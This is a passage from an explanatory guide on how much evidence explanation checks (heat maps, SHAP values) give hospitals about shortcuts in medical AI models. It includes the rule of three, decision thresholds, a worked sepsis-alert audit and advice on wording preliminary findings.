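If a problem affected 10% of images and the tool always showed it, an analyst who checked 30 randomly chosen heat maps would have about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of seeing no sign of it. Finding nothing wrong in 30 heat maps therefore makes a problem in more than about 10% of images unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a rarer one.

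This is an example of the rule of three. If none of n randomly chosen cases shows a problem, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the problem's frequency is about 3/n. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the frequency p, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The table gives the exact limits because the approximation is inaccurate for very small samples.

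| Clean heat maps | Highest compatible frequency if the tool always shows the problem | If it shows the problem half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | No limit |
| 30 | 9.5% | 19% |
| 100 | 3% | 6% |
| 300 | 1% | 2% |

The three heat maps that COVID-Net's developers published could not have ruled out that the model relied on a shortcut in most of the X-rays, even if the tool had been perfect and the images had been chosen at random. Joseph Janizek, who helped audit the Covid-19 models, told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that a model might appear to behave well on a few X-rays, and that problems become clear only over many images.

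The limit applies to each patient group separately. If three of the 30 heat maps are from children, the limit for children is the one in the row for three. For a problem that the tool never shows, such as a blur that people cannot see, clean heat maps set no limit, however many there are.

These percentages measure how many images a problem affects, not how likely the model is to have a fault. That likelihood also depends on how common faults are in models of that kind.

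### Decisions a check can support

A hospital can act on a flag from a quick explanation check if it can easily undo the action or if no patient depends on the model yet. It needs outcome data before making decisions that rely on the model being accurate.

| Decision | Evidence needed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate a complaint | Quick check | It takes hours and changes nothing for patients |
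| Pause a model | A flag, ideally confirmed by an editing test | The hospital can switch the model back on |
| Choose which patient group to validate first | Quick check | A wrong guess only delays the right group |
| Reject a candidate model | A flag, ideally confirmed by an editing test | No patient depends on it yet |
| Approve a model | Outcome data | A clean check does not measure accuracy |
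| Set an alert threshold | Outcome data | Missed cases and false alarms both depend on it |
| Move a model to a new site | Outcome data from that site | Patients, equipment and practice differ |
| Declare a fault repaired | Outcome data from after the repair | The model may have switched to another fault |

With the assumed rates, 62% of flagged models have no serious shortcut, so a hospital with only one promising candidate should run the editing test before rejecting it because of a flag. If the hospital is choosing among several similar products, it loses less by skipping the test and moving on to the next one.

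The hip fracture model shows why checking a threshold or a new site requires outcome data. When Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested it on 81 images from Stanford, the AUC was still 0.980, so the model still ranked patients well. However, the balance between sensitivity and specificity at the original threshold, chosen in Adelaide, had shifted substantially, which they describe as a barrier to safe use. Heat maps could have looked perfect at both hospitals because they do not depend on the threshold.

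It is easy to overrate a repair because the tool that revealed the fault can also seem to confirm that the fault is gone. For example, cropping the markers out of the Covid-19 X-rays did not improve performance at other hospitals.

Hospital staff usually cannot change a vendor's model, but Liu and colleagues point out that they can change the circumstances in which they use it, for example by excluding patients for whom it tends to fail. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu says that staff can use audit results to make a model safer or to withdraw it completely, but does not mention using them to approve one. Liu and colleagues also caution that their method of listing possible failures is meant to guide thinking and does not establish whether a model is acceptable.

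### How harm, reversibility and existing evidence shift the line

How strong the evidence has to be before a hospital pauses a model depends on what each mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the model has a serious fault, H the harm done by running a faulty model for a week, and B the benefit of running a sound one for a week. Pausing is better if pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which is the same as

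p > B / (B + H)

A hospital will rarely know H and B, but a rough ratio is enough to use the formula with the assumed rates:

- If the harm equals the benefit, the hospital should pause above 50%. A flag, at 38%, is not enough, but a confirmed flag, at 92%, is.
- If the harm is three times the benefit, the cut-off is 25% and a flag is enough.
- If the harm is nine times the benefit, the cut-off is 10%. Even after a clean check the probability is 14%, so the model should not run until validation has produced better evidence.

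A model that sorts a radiologist's reading list might belong in the first group, because the radiologist still reads every scan. A model that decides which patients go home without seeing a doctor could belong in the last group.

Reversibility matters because a pause does little harm if it is short and staff have another way to do the job. The health systems in the 2026 study of the Epic sepsis model depended on their alerts, so switching them off could have harmed patients. A hospital can reduce this risk by pausing the model on only one ward. It can also hide the output while the model keeps calculating scores, and this silent trial produces some of the evidence needed to end the pause. A surgeon cannot undo an operation performed because of a wrong prediction, so a model that influences such decisions needs strong evidence before anyone uses it.

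The hospital's starting probability depends on the evidence it already has. The next table varies only that probability and keeps the same assumed rates for the check.

| What the hospital already knows | Assumed starting probability | After a flag | After a clean check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A recent local validation went well, with separate results for patient groups | 5% | 12% | 3% |
| Little beyond the vendor's summary | 20% | 38% | 14% |
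| The training images of sick and healthy people came from different hospitals | 50% | 71% | 38% |

If a model has done well in local validation, a flag justifies an editing test but rarely justifies pausing the model. The starting probability should not be zero, because validation can miss some shortcuts. If a model's training data resembles that of the Covid-19 models, a clean check leaves the hospital about as worried as a flag would in the middle row.

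Gerdes argues that low stakes also reduce the need for explanations. A Danish hospital uses an opaque algorithm to decide which patients with knee problems get an MRI scan straight away. In Gerdes's view, the radiologist and the patient do not need reasons for each output, because they can rely on the algorithm's certification, performance monitoring and agreement with national guidelines. Gerdes's argument therefore still depends on validation, even though the stakes are low.

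### A sepsis alert from complaint to decision

At a hypothetical hospital, a sepsis alert has run on the surgical wards for six months, and the nurses complain that nine out of ten alerts are false. Their complaint is about the alert's positive predictive value, which an explanation cannot measure, but a quick check might show why the alert goes off so often.

On day 1, an analyst confirms which version of the model is running and that its data feeds work, then calculates marginal SHAP values for 100 surgical and 100 medical patients chosen at random from those who set off the alert. The hospital's inpatients serve as the reference group. Recent antibiotics have the largest value for 58 of the surgical patients but only 12 of the medical ones. A surgeon says this is probably because most surgical patients get antibiotics around the time of their operation to prevent infection, and the model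 may be treating these as a sign that a doctor suspects one.

On day 2, the analyst deletes the preventive antibiotics from the 100 surgical records and runs the model again. The scores of 60 patients fall below the alert threshold. As a control, the analyst instead deletes intravenous fluids, another routine order that the model uses, and only three scores fall below the threshold. The model clearly depends on the antibiotics entry, but nobody knows yet how many of the 60 patients had sepsis.

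On day 3, the safety committee hides the alert on the surgical wards, where nurses go back to checking every patient for sepsis every four hours. The model keeps scoring in the background, and the medical wards keep their alert. The committee does not suppress every alert that disappears when antibiotics are removed from the model's input, because that would amount to introducing a new, untested alert system. If the surgical wards had no other way to screen patients, it would probably be safer to leave the alert on for the three weeks that the next step takes.

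**Days 4 to 24.** The hospital already has the outcomes of the 1,800 patients admitted to the surgical wards in the past six months. Clinicians who cannot see the alert's scores review the records of possible cases and confirm sepsis in 72. They do not count every antibiotic order as a sign of sepsis, because that would build the alert's fault into the outcome. The analyst then compares the original alert with a version that ignores preventive antibiotics.

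| | Original alert | Ignoring preventive antibiotics |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who set off the alert | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, patients with sepsis | 50 | 46 |
| False alarms | 450 | 154 |
| Sensitivity | 69% | 64% |
| Positive predictive value | 10% | 23% |

The nurses were right. The change would avoid 296 false alarms but miss four more patients with sepsis, or one for every 74 false alarms avoided. Four out of 72 is an uncertain estimate, and the true share could be as high as 13%, which would mean about one missed patient for every 30 false alarms avoided. The committee has decided to accept at most 20 false alarms to find one more case, so it would prefer the new version even then.

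On day 25, the committee asks the vendor to exclude preventive antibiotics from the model's input. The new version runs silently for two weeks to check that the live system can distinguish preventive antibiotics from other ones. About six patients will develop sepsis in that time, far too few to measure sensitivity again. If the system can make the distinction, the alert goes back on. The nurses continue their own checks because the new version missed 26 of the 72 cases. The committee schedules another validation after 100 more cases, which will take about 250 days to accumulate.

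The explanation check saved time by pointing to one input and one group of wards, but the decision to change the model depended on the 72 confirmed cases. Even if the SHAP plots had shown only fever and fast breathing, the alert would still have been wrong nine times out of ten, and the hospital would have needed to review the records.

### Wording a preliminary finding

Between day 2 and day 24, this hospital has a preliminary finding that staff could misread. Some might conclude that the alert is useless, and others that the problem is solved because someone has found its cause.

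*Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* (Stan, Stiglic and Juarez, 2026) recommends that claims about explanations match the evidence. It lists discrimination, physiological plausibility, faithfulness, user comprehension and patient benefit as separate properties. Evidence of one is a reason to test the others but does not replace those tests. Analysts reporting a preliminary finding should therefore state what they observed, what remains unknown and what staff should do in the meantime.

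| Easy to misread | Better |
|---|---|
| SHAP confirms that the model uses clinically relevant inputs. | SHAP values for 100 randomly chosen patients showed no unexpected inputs. This check did not measure accuracy and is not a reason to approve the model or extend its use. |
| We found no artefacts in the heat maps. | None of 30 randomly chosen heat maps showed an artefact. Artefacts could still affect up to about 10% of images, or more if the method misses some. |
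| The sepsis alert is wrong about surgical patients. | Deleting preventive antibiotics from the record cancelled 60 of 100 alerts. We do not know how many of those 60 patients had sepsis. Keep responding to alerts until the safety committee decides. |
| Retraining has fixed the marker problem. | Swapping the marker no longer changes the output for 200 test images. We have not measured sensitivity since the retraining, so the fault remains open. |

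Words such as "validated", "passed" and "safe" do not belong in any of these statements, because readers will take them to mean that someone compared the model's predictions with patient outcomes. "Clinically plausible" also needs care because it can sound like a judgement of the model.

The record should also name the model's version, the explanation tool and its settings, the reference group, and how the analyst chose the cases. Without these details, a colleague who later gets a different plot cannot tell whether the model has changed or only the method. The hospital should also make someone responsible for the finding and set a date by which it will test the finding against outcomes or withdraw it. Otherwise, staff may treat an old preliminary finding as a completed validation.
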